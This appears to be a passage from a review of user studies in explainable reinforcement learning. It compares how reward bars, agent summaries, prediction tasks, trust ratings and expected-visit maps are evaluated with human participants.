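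In Septon's driving study, satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the groups, even though the groups with bars were more accurate. In Pac-Man, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, bars or both gave average satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, compared with 4.93 for people who saw only videos of random states. People who saw bars were therefore about as satisfied as those who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos. Towers and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that ratings and performance diverge, but they wrongly describe its task as choosing the better of two agents.

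These ratings may partly reflect the effort of reading the explanations. Anderson's participants reported that reward bars take work to read, and people may dislike that work even when it helps them understand the agent. Satisfaction still matters, because users can ignore an explanation they find tiring. But Khan's study measured mainly satisfaction, so it gives little evidence about whether people understood the agent.

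### What each test measures

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation affects what people do, and that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. A test for engineers looking for faults may be useless for people who work alongside an agent.

It is easy to score people's predictions of the agent's next action, because researchers only have to check what the agent did. But people can sometimes guess the answer, and predicting one step correctly may be weak evidence that they understand a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Explanations that name the chosen action, such as reward difference explanations, also can't be shown before the prediction, because they give away the answer. Anderson and colleagues showed the explanation after each prediction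 instead, so their test measured what people had learned from earlier decisions. That is harder than reading an answer off a chart, which may be one reason for the low scores.

Questions about goals or preferences suit agents that plan ahead, but they require researchers to train several agents with different rewards. The results also depend heavily on how the explanation presents the reward. Septon's bars showed almost exactly the information needed to answer the question, while the reward forecasts in the goal study left out the names. The bars' success and the forecasts' weak results therefore don't provide a fair comparison between splitting a value by type and splitting it by time.

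An engineer most needs to know whether an explanation helps people spot a faulty agent, and these studies offer only indirect evidence. Anderson and colleagues asked participants at each decision about any misbehaviour they had seen, but the count of eight who noticed the agent's paranoia comes from participants' general descriptions at the end. In the goal study, the agent that tried to lose a life stands in for one with a badly designed reward, and participants recognised it from videos 45% of the time. Neither study asked people to find the cause of a fault or fix it, although the researchers who developed the Lunar Lander and Tug of War explanations used their own tools for this.

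Trust is even harder to test. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study with two tasks. In one, people use a readable version of a policy to predict an agent's actions in Atari games. In the other, they watch clips of the original and the readable policy and rate how much they trust each. Similar ratings would show that people view the two policies similarly. To learn whether the trust is deserved, researchers would also have to compare the ratings with how well the agents play.

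### Expected visits

None of these experiments asked people to read a map of expected visits. Yau and colleagues present belief maps only through worked examples that they interpret themselves, and Lee does the same with occupancy contrasts.

Khan's study comes closest to testing explanations by expected state visits, because its course explanations include expected visit counts. But the course adviser plans only three terms ahead and does not discount, so the 0.86 in one explanation is the chance of finishing with six courses. The students never had to interpret a discounted number like the 12.71 in the handwashing system. Khan and colleagues intended the handwashing explanations for caregivers but tested only the course explanations.

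*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses visit counts differently, to choose which moments to show people. With 82 participants, the study tested eleven kinds of summary, including clips of the states an agent visits most often and clips of those it visits least often. Such clips can show people what an agent usually does, but showing them doesn't test whether people can read the counts.

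The videos in the goal study and in COViz also show where an agent might go, one path at a time. A map averages over many paths, so it includes unlikely outcomes, but people need to understand discounted counts to read it. A useful experiment would show people the difference map for the delivery robot, where the ditch is one of the faintest squares, and ask them why the robot avoids the bridge.
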